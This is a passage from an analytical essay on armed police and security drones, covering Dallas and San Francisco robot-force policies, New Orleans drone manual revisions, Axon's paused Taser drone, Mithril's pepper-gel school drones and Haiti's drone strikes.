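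In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. The local prosecutor said that a grand jury has to examine every police shooting. Grand jurors decide only whether the evidence supports a criminal charge, and they don't publish reasons. Their decision fits Seth Stoughton's view that the method hardly matters once deadly force is justified, but it sets no precedent for later police use of robots. The public also had little material with which to check the decision, because officials had refused news organisations' requests for the autopsies, surveillance video and negotiation transcripts on the grounds that the investigation was still open.

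### What a Dallas chief can authorise

Dallas later wrote a permission rule for drones, in a section of the Dallas Police Department's *General Orders* (2023) called "Arming of UAS" (unmanned aircraft systems). The Dallas Express quotes the rule as barring officers from deploying "any type of projectile, chemical agent, or electrical current weapon" from a city drone unless the chief authorises it. A department spokeswoman told the newspaper that Dallas had no armed drones and no plans for any.

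The rule wouldn't have covered the 2016 killing, because it applies only to aircraft. It also leaves explosives off the list, though they are the only weapon Dallas police are known to have used in this way, and a bomb dropped from a drone might count as a projectile. Fort Worth's rule is almost the same, but it includes explosives and also lets the chief's "designee" give approval.

Even in Dallas, an acting chief could presumably authorise a weapon in the chief's place. Under the General Orders, command passes down a list of senior officers whenever the chief is incapacitated or out of the city.

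The Dallas Express compared the policies of other Texas departments and found that they qualify their bans in different ways. San Antonio bars weapons on small drones, and its special operations section adds that drones should not normally be a force option. But in critical incidents that call for "extraordinary counter measures", the chief or a designee can approve a plan that uses one. The police in Athens, Texas, ban weapons on drones but apply the ordinary rules on force to a drone "if utilized as a Use of Force option", possibly with ramming in mind.

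None of this wording requires a person to aim or fire. State law bars deadly force by an autonomous drone, but the Dallas rule would not stop a chief from authorising a drone whose software decides whom to pepper-spray. The rule also does not specify whether the chief must approve each use or can approve a weapon once for all future flights.

A police chief's approval can't replace federal permission. Section 363 bans dangerous weapons on drones, and the ban appears to apply to police. The Dallas Express argues that the FAA's Part 107 rules bind police only if a department adopts them, but even if that is right, section 363 is a separate law.

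The choice between approving each use and approving in advance will matter more as drones get faster to the scene. In May 2026 Dallas demonstrated its new DFR programme with an unarmed drone that took off by itself from the roof of a fire station. Government Technology's *Dallas Drone as First Responder Program Takes to the Skies* reports that each station is meant to cover a two-mile radius, and that the drones can fly at up to 35 miles an hour. At that speed a drone reaches the edge of its area in about three and a half minutes:

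- 2 miles ÷ 35 miles per hour × 60 = 3.4 minutes

In 2016 the police negotiated for about two hours before they sent in the robot, so they had plenty of time to reach Brown. If Dallas ever armed its first-responder drones, officers would often not have time to find the chief, brief him and get a considered answer before the drone arrived. The department could make the drone wait, but it would face strong pressure to let a more junior officer decide or to have the chief sign an authorization in advance. Either change would weaken the protection the rule is supposed to give.

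### San Francisco's vote and reversal

In San Francisco, elected politicians had to decide who could authorise police to kill someone with a robot, because AB 481 required the department to get their approval for its military equipment policy. The equipment included ground robots, and police wanted the policy to cover using one to kill.

In *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, Har and Lauer (2022) report that the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 on November 29, 2022, to let police use robots armed with explosives. Police could do so in extreme situations where lives were at stake and they had no alternative. Only a few of the department's highest-ranking officers could authorise this.

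The police made an argument close to Borchardt's. They said they had no plans to put guns on robots, but wanted to be able to send an explosive charge towards a violent suspect when an officer who went in might die. The argument is serious, and Dallas is a real example of that situation. It is weaker as a reason for a permanent power, because someone still has to judge under pressure that no alternative exists, and the Dallas team took some time to reject its alternatives.

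The supervisors reversed their decision a week later, after a public outcry. They barred deadly force by robot for the time being and sent the clause back to a committee.

The machines were remotely controlled, a senior officer would have had to agree, and nobody had proposed letting software decide. Many residents still objected, so human control plainly wasn't enough to reassure them. The board's reversal is weak evidence about whether they were right, because it was responding to public anger a week after voting the other way by a large majority.

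The International Association of Chiefs of Police also appeals to public opinion. Its policy is that police drones should carry no weapons of any kind, partly because armed drones could turn communities against unarmed ones. Enemark (2021), in *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing*, calls this argument pragmatic rather than principled and points out that it would weaken if the public came to accept armed drones.

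Police departments may not buy a weapon even if they're allowed to use it. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that companies had already developed special mines for ending standoffs and found that police didn't want them. But low sales don't rule out another improvised weapon, because Dallas police made their killer robot from a robot and explosives they already had.

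San Francisco later adopted much stricter wording for its drones. The San Francisco Police Department's *Department Drone Policy Unit Order* (2024) bans weapons of any kind and adds that a drone "shall not be a force option", which would also prohibit ramming someone with an unarmed drone. The order covers both preprogrammed and remotely controlled aircraft, so switching to autopilot wouldn't avoid the ban.

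It also has a second officer, the visual observer, operate any attachments while the pilot flies. This division of work works well for a loudspeaker. If a future policy kept it but allowed weapons, one person would steer the drone and another would fire. Both functions would be under manual control, but each officer might assume that the other had checked for bystanders.

### Three versions of the New Orleans manual

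New Orleans police changed their rule on armed drones twice in the summer of 2026, and ended up roughly where they had started. 404 Media compared the three versions of the department's drone manual:

- The manual of February 2024 banned "weapons of any kind".
- A version dated June 21, 2026 allowed weapons with the written approval of the superintendent, who heads the department.
- The version of July 1, 2026 banned "weapons or hazardous materials of any kind".

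The city council was considering money for more drones at the time. At a public meeting in April, Councilman Freddie King asked whether any of the drones were armed, and Police Captain Samuel Palumbo said no. On June 24 the council voted 4–3 to spend $250,000 on expanding the DFR programme in the French Quarter. The department had told council members that those drones would not carry weapons.

Meanwhile, the June version was on the department's website. A local activist group, Eye on Surveillance, noticed the new wording and began calling council members. The manual disappeared from the site on June 30, and the stricter version replaced it.

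The department says the earlier versions were drafts "presented for review" before it adopted the current policy, and that it has no intention of arming drones. It didn't answer 404 Media's questions about how or why it had published the draft. Its explanation is plausible, since departments do circulate drafts, but it doesn't account for why someone replaced a two-year-old flat ban with a power to grant exceptions.

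What police told the council could also have been true under the June draft. The department could have had no plan to arm a drone even though its manual allowed the superintendent to authorize one later by signing a document. If that draft had stayed in force, the manual would not have required another council vote before police armed a drone. Federal law would still have applied, and Matthew Guariglia of EFF told 404 Media that he couldn't see how armed police drones could be legal.

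As in Dallas, the condition in the draft was signed approval. The superintendent's signature would have satisfied it whether an officer steered the drone and fired by hand or software did both.

In August 2026 the New Orleans council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drone operations, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Regular reports should make it harder for the programme to change unnoticed. But they come out after the flights, possibly months later, so they can't replace a rule about who fires. They would help show who fires only if the department had to list what each drone carried and which functions software had performed.

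The manufacturer may not be much of a check either. Skydio, which supplies drones to New Orleans, wrote in 2020 that it would not put weapons on its drones and would oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had got some things wrong in this area, and that the people risking their lives should decide how to use the drones. Bry was answering a question about the military, but a police chief could make the same argument.

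### Whether distance makes force safer

If a senior officer approves the weapon and a pilot controls every movement, there may still be a problem with using force from somewhere else. Enemark examines this without assuming any automation at all. The article judges remote force by three principles drawn from human rights standards for police:

- *Necessity*: police may use force only if nothing milder would work, only as much as they need, and only when they can't wait.
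- *Proportionality*: the expected harm, including harm to bystanders, must not exceed what the threat justifies.
- *Precaution*: police must plan operations so that they are less likely to need force in the first place.

The best argument for keeping officers at a distance is that frightened officers make mistakes. Police who feared for their lives have mistaken a phone for a gun and shot the person reaching for it. A drone pilot has no such fear and can wait to see what the object is. Enemark cites Northern Ireland, where police used force much less after they received body-length shields and fireproof overalls. The comparison is encouraging, but those officers were still standing in front of the people they were policing and could see and hear as much as before.

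A drone's camera may not show a person's demeanour well, and its pilot can't feel how hard the drone is hitting someone. Stanley, the ACLU analyst who watched the San Francisco videos, has argued that remote officers are more likely to misjudge when to use force and to use too much of it.

Distance also rules out the mildest kinds of force. An officer who is present can hold someone's arm, push them back with a palm or put them in handcuffs. The mildest force a drone can use is a Taser, a rubber bullet or a chemical spray. It can broadcast a warning, but if the person gives up, nobody is there to make the arrest. This seems to be Enemark's strongest objection, because a better camera wouldn't fix it. A department could reduce the problem by keeping officers nearby, though that would put some of them back in danger.

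These points lead to different answers in different emergencies. Enemark thinks an armed drone would probably be justified against a lone sniper firing on a crowd from a tall building. A shot from directly overhead might be less likely to pass through the sniper and hit someone else, although it could ricochet off a hard surface. If a hostage-taker is surrounded by hostages, however, an officer on the scene can negotiate, judge the person's mood and immediately accept a surrender.

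Enemark also worries that flying drones over an angry crowd could make a riot worse, even if a pilot steers them very carefully. Tear gas can cause panic or a stampede however police deliver it. People who can't see any officers may also doubt that police need protecting, and become angrier because they can't fight back.

The Dallas killing is hard to judge by these principles, even with what is now public. Johnson had killed five people, and Brown believed he would hurt more officers. He could fire through the walls and might have broken out. But the team had contained him, and Enemark cites a test under which police may use force on someone only if they must act within "seconds, not hours". The robot meant that officers didn't have to approach Johnson, but it didn't give them a gentler way to stop him. The case for necessity still seems fairly strong if one accepts that the containment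 might have failed. That case depends on the walls, the exits and the state of the negotiations, and having a human drive the robot doesn't help to assess them.

Enemark also points out that the *Graham* test refers to a reasonable officer "on the scene", which on a strict reading would exclude any remote pilot. That reading is probably too strict, since the Court wasn't considering officers who act through a camera. But a court could take the phrase as a reason to ask why no officer was there.

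### Force at the press of a button

The same pilot could, on different days, be calm and therefore wait, as Enemark describes, or find force easy and therefore use it, as Guariglia worries.

The Conversation's *Armed police drones not necessarily a bad idea* is more optimistic. It argues that with tight rules, warrants and non-lethal weapons, armed drones might reduce deaths, because a pilot couldn't plant a weapon on someone or make up a story afterwards. A complete recording would make lying harder. Warrants are a less realistic safeguard, since police are most likely to want an armed drone in emergencies, when there is no time to get a warrant.

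*'Drones for good'*, a study of the Dutch national police drone team, found that officers felt physically removed from "real" operations and emotionally removed from the core of their profession, which they saw as serving and protecting people. They were still strongly committed to police values. The study also notes that military drone operators can suffer more psychological harm because they see the results in such detail. So distance doesn't reliably make people indifferent. The study can't show what would happen if the Dutch drones carried weapons, and an officer who is badly upset after using force may still have found it easy to start using it.

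Enemark worries mostly about how likely a given use of force is to be a mistake, while Guariglia worries about how often police use force at all.

*Illustration 5.* Suppose that officers on foot use force in 20 out of 100 standoffs, and that 20% of those uses are mistakes. That makes 4 mistakes. Now suppose that drone pilots, being calmer, are wrong only 10% of the time. (All these rates are invented.)

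- If pilots use force 30 times, they make 30 × 0.10 = 3 mistakes.
- If pilots use force 50 times, they make 50 × 0.10 = 5 mistakes.

Drones lead to fewer mistakes as long as pilots use force fewer than 40 times. If the poor camera view cancels out the benefit of staying calm, so that pilots are also wrong 20% of the time, any increase in the use of force means more mistakes. These totals don't account for how serious each mistake is, and one made with a less-lethal weapon might do less harm than a gunshot. But they show how a department could truthfully report that its pilots are more careful than its patrol officers while injuring more people by mistake.

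EFF warns that police tend to end up using equipment meant for extreme cases on protests and petty crime. In this example, that would raise the number of uses from 30 towards 50.

If force becomes too easy for the pilot, requiring a commander's permission could make it harder again, because the pilot would have to call a senior officer and explain why nothing milder would work. The call would do more good if the commander had to ask specific questions, such as whether the person can still surrender, who else is nearby and what happens if police wait ten minutes. The commander would have to give permission during the incident, because a chief who signed an approval months earlier couldn't have known the answers. The pilot would also need the power to refuse or stop after the commander agreed, because the person might drop the gun during the call.

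## Drones against school shooters: Axon's plan and the Mithril trials

A commander needs a minute or two to ask a pilot several questions before permitting force, and a school shooting may not allow that. Two American companies have proposed keeping drones inside schools so that a pilot can confront the gunman within seconds. Axon announced a Taser drone in 2022 and paused the project within days. Mithril Defense, a startup in Austin, Texas, is now testing drones with pepper gel in a handful of schools. Both companies promised that people would control the drones, so critics have mostly asked who those people would be, how far away they would sit and how well they could see.

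### Axon's Taser drone

Axon announced its plan on June 2, 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022) describes a small, light Taser that would fit on a drone or a ground robot. According to Barrett (2022), the drones would sit in school ceilings, in housings like smoke detectors, until a trained pilot took control remotely. Rappler reported that they would fire at a target about 40 feet away, whereas the company's handheld Taser 7 reaches 25 feet at most. Axon expected to have a working prototype in 2023 and a finished product in 2024.

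Axon's engineers were writing "targeting algorithms" to help the pilot aim, but every decision to use force would belong to an identified operator who had "agreed to take legal and moral responsibility" for it.

This promise goes further than requiring a human to press the trigger, because it also makes someone answerable for the shot. It is less clear what the operator would lose after a bad shot. American police officers almost never pay damages themselves, since their employers cover them, and a promise to a manufacturer wouldn't change that.

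### The vote against a police trial

Axon had an ethics board of 12 outside advisers, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police. In 2021 the company told the board about Project ION, a plan to put Tasers on police drones and robots. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), written by nine former members and staff of the Policing Project, gives the board's account of what followed.

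The board considered only the use that it found most persuasive. If a suspect has a weapon, an officer may not be able to get close enough to use a Taser safely, and may shoot instead. A Taser on a drone could save that suspect's life. Before voting, the board drew up conditions for a trial in a few cities, including these:

- A person must decide on each firing. An operator could not give the drone a standing instruction, such as to fire at anyone holding a gun.
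- The Taser stays locked until a supervisor confirms that firing it would comply with the department's policy.
- The operator must be at the scene and, unless it would be dangerous, have a direct view of both the drone and the suspect.
- Independent auditors must check any aiming software for racial and other bias.
- Elected legislators must authorise the drone before police use it. (One member thought an internal policy was enough.)

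The lock would stop the weapon from firing without a commander's permission, so a pilot in a hurry couldn't skip that step. The ban on standing instructions also requires each human decision to apply to a particular shot, which the Texas law does not.

In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial, even assuming Axon would meet every condition. The majority mainly doubted that police departments enforce their own policies, and noted that legal immunity often protects officers who break them. The country has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and Axon could not know who would operate the drones. One study found that Florida police agencies employed just under 1,100 previously fired officers in an average year.

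The four members in the minority gave more weight to the more than 1,000 people American police shoot dead each year. They thought the conditions were strict enough to justify a small trial.

Board members also asked whether a new weapon would lead police to use force more often. Axon paid for a review of research on ordinary Tasers, which found only three studies that could say anything about cause and effect:

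- In Chicago, use of force rose by 10% overall after officers received Tasers, and they used their guns no less. Force incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012.
- In Britain, officers used force 23% more often on shifts that included someone with a Taser. But the more aggressive officers may have signed up for Taser training first.
- In Las Vegas, officers replaced more serious kinds of force with the Taser, but only in a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

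The evidence is thin, but the two studies of real policing support Guariglia's worry that police use force more when it becomes easier. An officer with an ordinary Taser still has to stand near the suspect.

### Resignations and a long pause

Axon announced its school plan less than three weeks after the vote, before the board had explained its reasons to the company. The board had never assessed armed drones in schools. Nine members resigned on June 6. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings, and objected to the constant camera surveillance that would guide it.

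Mecole Jordan-McBride, one of the nine who resigned, had voted for the police trial, so the resignations did not come only from the majority that had voted against it. She told The Record, in *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, that the school plan "felt fanciful".

The plan also faced strong practical objections. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which a Taser can't penetrate, and they go into rooms and close the door. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, recalled that the company proposed cutting holes in all the doors in response.

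Axon paused the project, but its chief executive, Rick Smith, kept promoting the idea. In January 2023 the company told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea, not a product, and a long way off. The planned 2024 release date passed, and there is no public sign that Axon has resumed the work.

In November 2026, Axon announced a $1.2 billion deal with Skydio that makes Axon the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). The deal doesn't involve arming the drones, but it means that the maker of the Taser will sell drones that many departments already fly. If Axon revived its plan for armed drones, it would probably find the engineering and sales much easier than in 2022.

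### From the alarm to the pepper gel

Mithril calls its system Campus Guardian Angel, and many reports also use that name for the company. A response starts when someone at the school raises an alarm by pressing a wearable button or tapping an app. Justin Marston, the chief executive, says in Central Florida Public Media's *3 states are testing out drones* (2026) that the drones come out only when a staff member has reported an imminent threat to life.

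Mithril's operations staff in Austin can investigate the alert while they activate the drones, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings* (2026). A drone may therefore be in the air before anyone has confirmed that there is a gunman. Launching this early seems reasonable as long as the drone only looks around, since a false alarm would frighten some students but not injure them.

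The drones wait in armoured boxes near the ceiling. Company officials told WFTV that the drones can launch within five seconds. Pilots in Austin, more than 1,000 miles from the first Florida school, steer them using the drones' cameras and a 3D map of the building the company made beforehand. The school also shares live video from its security cameras. Mithril recruits its pilots from competitive drone racing, and KTNV reports that most are champions or competitors.

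Doors are a problem for Mithril, as they were for Axon, because somebody has to open them for the drones. Blad (2026) writes in *Drones to Stop School Shootings* that the drones carry lances for breaking windows, but that these don't work on glass with a ballistic film. Teachers lock their doors in a shooting, and some schools fit that film to keep gunmen out. The drones are therefore best suited to a gunman in a corridor, cafeteria or gym, and much less suited to one who has shut himself in a classroom, as the Uvalde gunman did.

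Marston says that while the pilots fly, their colleagues talk to the approaching officers through an earpiece so that the officers know what they are walking into. The drones also stream live video to the police, according to ClickOrlando's *Deltona High School will deploy new drones for emergencies on campus* (2026).

Someone then has to identify the gunman. The Current (2026) reports Mithril's claim that the drones can "confirm the shooter's identity". Presumably, a Mithril employee compares the drone video with what teachers have reported and cameras have shown. OECD's *AI-Powered Emergency Response Drones Deployed at Deltona High School* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, lists AI gun detection as part of the system. Bill King, the other co-founder, says that AI does not operate the drones. Both could be true if software flags a possible gun and people do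 everything else.

The team's response depends on what the gunman is doing. Khristof Oborski, who directs the company's tactical operations, gave the news agency AFP two examples, reported in Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026). If a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, staff can use the drone's two-way radio to persuade the child to put it down. If someone is already shooting people, the team goes "straight to" ramming or pepper gel. The drones also have sirens and strobe lights to distract an attacker.

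That doesn't quite match the public radio account, which describes ramming as a last resort. The order matters because ramming can do real damage.

*Illustration 6.* A drone weighing two pounds (0.91 kg) hits someone at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second. A baseball weighs about 0.145 kg, and a fast pitch travels at 90 mph, or 40.2 metres per second. Their energies are:

- Drone: ½ × 0.91 × 17.9² = about 146 joules
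- Baseball: ½ × 0.145 × 40.2² = about 117 joules

The drone hits somewhat harder than a fast pitch, and it has propellers. That is clearly mild force to use against a person who is killing children, but it could cause a serious head injury if the pilot mistakes a student for the gunman. DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026) reports that Mithril accepts that its drones might accidentally injure students.

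### Company pilots and the decision to use force

Campus Guardian Angel involves less automation than the drones that police send to emergency calls. A person raises the alarm, and the company says people also fly the drones and decide when to use the gel or ram the target. Software supplies the map and possibly a gun alert. The pilot flies the drone from the moment it leaves its box, so an autopilot never hands over control. The pilot still starts without an understanding of the scene and, as in any takeover, needs time to form one.

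Unusually, company employees both fly the drones and direct the pilots, who Marston says fly "under the direction of our tactical teams". The police are on the line and could presumably ask the team to stop, but there appears to be no public rule that an officer must approve force first, or that the company must obey an officer who objects.

The North Dakota law and the Dallas policy wouldn't apply here because they restrict only police. The federal weapons rule is broader, but the FAA mainly regulates outdoor flight, so the rule may not cover a drone that stays in a corridor.

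The pilots would probably rely on the ordinary right to use force in defence of someone else. That right covers a person who really is stopping a gunman. States differ on how far it protects someone who makes a reasonable mistake about the target, and the pilot would be in Texas while the injured student would be in Florida, Georgia or Colorado. In *Pepper-Spraying Drones Deployed in Schools Raise Legal Questions*, Yona lists liability, student rights and privacy among the uncertainties.

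It is also uncertain whether the Fourth Amendment applies, because it restrains the government, not private companies. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), however, the Supreme Court held that a private doctor under contract to treat state prisoners was acting for the state. A company that a public school has engaged to stop gunmen seems to be in a fairly similar position. If a court agreed, the pilots might be easier to sue than police officers, because in *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997) the Court denied private prison guards the immunity that public guards would have. That would weaken one of the ethics board's objections to Taser drones, though a student would still have to prove that the force was unreasonable.

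Mithril's system meets some of the board's conditions for Axon, because people decide on force and legislators in two states voted to pay for trials. It clearly fails another, because the pilot is far from the scene. The board wanted the operator there to make sure that someone understood what was going on. Mithril relies instead on a map, cameras and a phone line to the teachers. In a building that its staff have studied, these could sometimes show them more than an officer at one end of a corridor can see. But this depends on every part of the system working during a shooting.

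There is also no public sign of a lock that a supervisor has to release. The tactical team's direction may serve the same purpose, but the law doesn't seem to require it, and Mithril could change it without anyone's permission.

### Three seconds in a corridor

Mithril aims to reach a gunman within 15 seconds. If launching takes five seconds, ten remain for the flight, and the drones fly at 30 to 50 mph indoors. The pilot has much less than ten seconds to look at the person at the far end.

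*Illustration 7.* A drone enters a 60-metre corridor at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), and someone with a gun is standing at the other end. The video reaches the pilot 0.2 seconds late.

- Time to fly the corridor: 60 ÷ 17.9 = 3.4 seconds
- Distance flown during the video delay: 17.9 × 0.2 = 3.6 metres

Now suppose that the pilot can't make out the person's clothes and hands until the drone is 20 metres away. The drone covers that distance in 1.1 seconds. The video delay uses up 0.2 seconds, and the pilot needs perhaps half a second to turn a decision into a movement of the controls. About 0.4 seconds are left for looking. (The delay, the 20 metres and the half-second are all assumptions.)

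In 0.4 seconds a pilot might notice that someone is holding a gun, but that doesn't identify them as the gunman, since other people in an American school may be armed. The first school in the trial has a full-time police officer and, according to KTNV, "guardians", which is Florida's name for armed school staff. A plain-clothes officer who ran in from the street would also have a gun out and might be moving towards the shots. A student might have just wrestled the weapon away from the gunman.

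Gun-detection software, however fast, wouldn't distinguish an armed guardian from the attacker, because it would flag both. It might be more useful to give guardians and officers small transmitters and program the drone not to ram or spray anyone carrying one. The pilot would still need to be able to override this restriction in case the attacker took a guardian's transmitter or was a guardian.

The pilot can also slow down. Suppose the drone flies the first 40 metres at 40 mph and the last 20 at 10 mph. The last stretch then takes 4.5 seconds instead of 1.1, which leaves the pilot about 3.8 seconds to look. The whole trip takes 6.7 seconds, so the pilot gets roughly nine times as long to look in exchange for a delay of a little over three seconds. (This ignores the time it takes to brake.)

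Three seconds is a long time when someone is firing at a class, but the pilot may not need the extra look then, because a muzzle flash or someone falling identifies the gunman better than a gun in a hand does. The slower approach makes most sense when nobody in view is shooting, which is also when Oborski says the team would try to talk. A written rule could let the pilot ram at full speed only after seeing the person fire, and require the pilot to look for a minimum time in every other case. There is no public sign that Mithril, or any state that funds it, has such a rule.

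### Where the trials stand

By late July 2026, schools were getting ready for the new term, and at least nine were fitting the drones, according to ABC7's *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026). They are in three states:

- Florida's legislature provided $557,000 for schools in three districts, as the Volusia Sheriff's Office's *Volusia County Schools selected for pilot program using drone tech* (2025) announced. Deltona High School, with about 1,700 students, went first.
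- Georgia budgeted $550,000 for five high schools. One of them, Forsyth Central, decided not to take part, and the other four were still evaluating the programme when The Current reported on it. The trial ends in June 2027 unless legislators add money.
- Colorado is the third state, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026).

The company is based in Texas and has held many of its demonstrations there. A district in Boerne let it run drills but has not signed a contract.

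A company spokesperson told the Tribune that the service costs about $8 per student a month, including installation. A school the size of Deltona, with 1,700 students, would pay about $163,000 a year. Marston has also quoted about 50 cents per square foot a year for schools that lease the equipment. The trial schools pay nothing because the states cover the cost. A district that paid for the drones itself would have to compare them with another armed officer, or with the counsellors and better supervision that the security consultant Kenneth Trump recommended on public radio.

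When term began in August, Deltona had 13 boxes with three drones each, in places such as the auditorium, cafeteria and gym. A speaker at the school told WTXL that the first stage was never meant to protect the whole building. A 15-second response is much easier to promise near the boxes than in a distant wing.

In October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) still described the 15 seconds as the company's goal. There appear to be no public reports of the drones confronting a real attacker and no published results from the trials.

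The trials will probably end without a real test. Blad counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in the United States between January and late May 2026. At that pace there would be roughly 30 in a year, spread over about 100,000 public schools. The chance that one of them happens at any of nine schools is about:

- 30 ÷ 100,000 × 9 = 0.27%, or 1 in 370

A year without a shooting will show almost nothing about whether the drones stop gunmen. The trials could still show how often staff press the button by mistake, how many drones fail to launch, and how long pilots take to reach an actor playing the gunman when they don't know where he is. States would learn more if they required Mithril to publish those figures.

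### Mannequins, bystanders and the first two minutes

EFF objected to the trials in June 2026, partly because the demonstrations it had seen online involved drones crashing into stationary mannequins in "pristine, controlled conditions". Unlike a real attacker, a mannequin doesn't run, shoot back or stand in a crowd. The objection is valid for ramming, which nobody could safely test at full speed on a volunteer, but it is less fair to the rest of the system. In the Boerne drills, drones searched a real school alongside police, delivered medical supplies to actors playing the injured and filmed a pretend gunman surrendering. Those drills tested searching and communication with moving people, but they couldn't show how a real attacker would react to a siren or pepper gel in the face.

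EFF also asks what happens if the gunman shoots at the drone and hits someone fleeing behind it. It isn't clear that the drones can see behind them. But King told KTNV, "If you're shooting at the drone, we love that", because the gunman is then not aiming at a child.

Both could be right, depending on which direction the drone comes from. If it comes up the corridor from behind a group of running students, the gunman's shots at it may hit them. If it comes from the other side, he has to turn away from the students to shoot at it, and a drone near the ceiling draws his fire upwards. The pilot's cameras and map might show which route is safer, but choosing it takes time, and the nearest box may be on the wrong side. This is a good reason to have a person plan the approach as well as approve the final hit.

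The company's main argument is about time. Its data suggest that most casualties in these attacks occur within the first two minutes, according to *Could drones inside classrooms prevent school shootings?*, a blog post by Volt AI, which also sells school security. Police usually take minutes to arrive. In Uvalde they took 77 minutes to confront and kill the gunman, though many had arrived long before.

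The exact share of casualties deserves some caution because it comes from a company with a product to sell. But the general point is hard to dispute, since an unopposed gunman can shoot many people in two minutes. If a drone really arrived after 15 seconds, it would have 105 seconds left to help. Even if it only made the gunman flinch and duck, that might give a class time to get out. A student sprayed by mistake would also usually recover, which is less certain for a student who is shot. This seems to justify accepting a higher risk of mistakes during a shooting already under way than at an ordinary standoff.

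However, the 15 seconds begin only after someone raises the alarm, and the person nearest the gunman may be running or already hurt. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant who testifies as an expert witness in lawsuits over school shootings, told Blad that several teachers often press their buttons at once, and that the gunman may have moved to another part of the building before anyone works out where he was. If finding the gunman takes 60 seconds instead of 15, the drone still has a minute left, but the company's case is much weaker.

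EFF also worries more broadly that armed drones in schools would make armed drones seem normal elsewhere. The company's ambitions support this worry. Marston told public radio that the drones could help "anywhere there's a mass gathering", which would include concerts and protests. Similarly, Axon's advisers first considered a police Taser drone for rare standoffs, and a few weeks later Axon proposed putting it in school ceilings. A legislature that wants the drones only for school shootings could write that limit into the grant.

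Growth might also make it harder to keep a human in control of every drone. Blad reports that Mithril has five pilots, so if each one steers a single drone, only five of Deltona's 39 drones could fly at once. That is probably enough for nine schools, but Mithril hopes to serve thousands, and at that scale false alarms alone could keep several teams busy. Letting software fly the drone to the right corridor would be an obvious way to need fewer pilots. Both Marston and Smith have compared their drones to fire sprinklers, which go off without a human decision. That is acceptable for sprinklers because a mistake does far less harm than one made by an armed drone could.

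## Armed drones already used by police: Haiti, India and Israel

Police and contractors in Haiti have carried out well over a hundred operations with armed drones, while the drones in American schools have not yet been used against a real attacker. Nothing in the UN and human rights reports on the Haitian operations suggests that software picks the targets, so they are a test of the claim that a human at the controls protects bystanders.

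### A task force outside the police

Gangs control or influence large parts of Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince, according to UN figures and statements in Xinhua's *UN documents 4,595 deaths from armed violence in Haiti* (2026). On March 1, 2025, Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé announced a task force to fight the gangs. *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), a report by the Haitian human rights network RNDDH, dates the first drone strike to the same time. The strike hit the base of gang leader Jimmy Chérizier, known as "Barbecue". The weapon is a quadcopter that carries explosives and blows up at the target instead of firing at it.

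The task force consists of Haitian police officers and staff of a foreign military company, as Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026) reports. The company is Vectus Global, led by Erik Prince, founder of the security contractor Blackwater. It sent nearly 200 people to Haiti under a one-year contract, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. The task force operates outside the normal oversight of the National Police. The US State Department licensed the company to export its services.

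It is less clear who controls the drones. The *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) from BINUH, the UN's office in Haiti, covers July to September 2025 and describes the company as supporting the drone operations. The edition for early 2026 describes the company as carrying them out. Police officers also handle the drones. In August 2025, two members of a SWAT team died when an unexploded drone went off while officers were handling it. RNDDH says that the government publicly acknowledged the drones only after this accident.

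No public rule sets out whom the operators may attack or when they must stop. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reports that the international community has received no information about the task force's mandate or membership. Amnesty International's *Haiti* asks the government to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework. The task force may have internal instructions, but nobody outside it can check whether a strike followed them.

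### How the operators choose targets

Security forces often use the drones in densely populated parts of the capital, according to Reuters' *1200 people dead as Haitian security forces ramp up targeting of gangs* (2026). The UN human rights office found evidence of deliberate, planned lethal force against people whom the operators had identified beforehand, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti violence kills over 5,500 in ten months, UN says*.

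Other strikes seem to be planned around a place. RNDDH lists at least twenty operations between March and October 2025, most of them against gang bases and gang-controlled neighbourhoods. One hit a makeshift toll post where a gang extorted money from drivers and pedestrians. The people at a toll post are likely to include the gang's victims, and a drone pilot may not be able to tell who is collecting the money and who is paying it.

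A camera can't show who belongs to a gang, so the operators need good information from the ground. RNDDH says they often lacked it because officials had squandered the intelligence budget. By October 2025 the drones had not hit any well-known gang leader. In March 2026 the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, still found that no major leader had been killed or arrested.

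### Counting the dead

Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations between March 1, 2025 and January 21, 2026. The dead included at least 43 adults who reportedly didn't belong to criminal groups, and 17 children. The operations injured another 738 people, at least 49 of whom reportedly weren't gang members. Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) reproduces Human Rights Watch's figures.

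The UN human rights office also counted 60 bystanders killed and 49 injured over almost the same period, though it included casualties from helicopter gunfire and counted 13 children among the dead. Since the totals match, the two organisations probably used some of the same data, so neither total should count as independent confirmation of the other.

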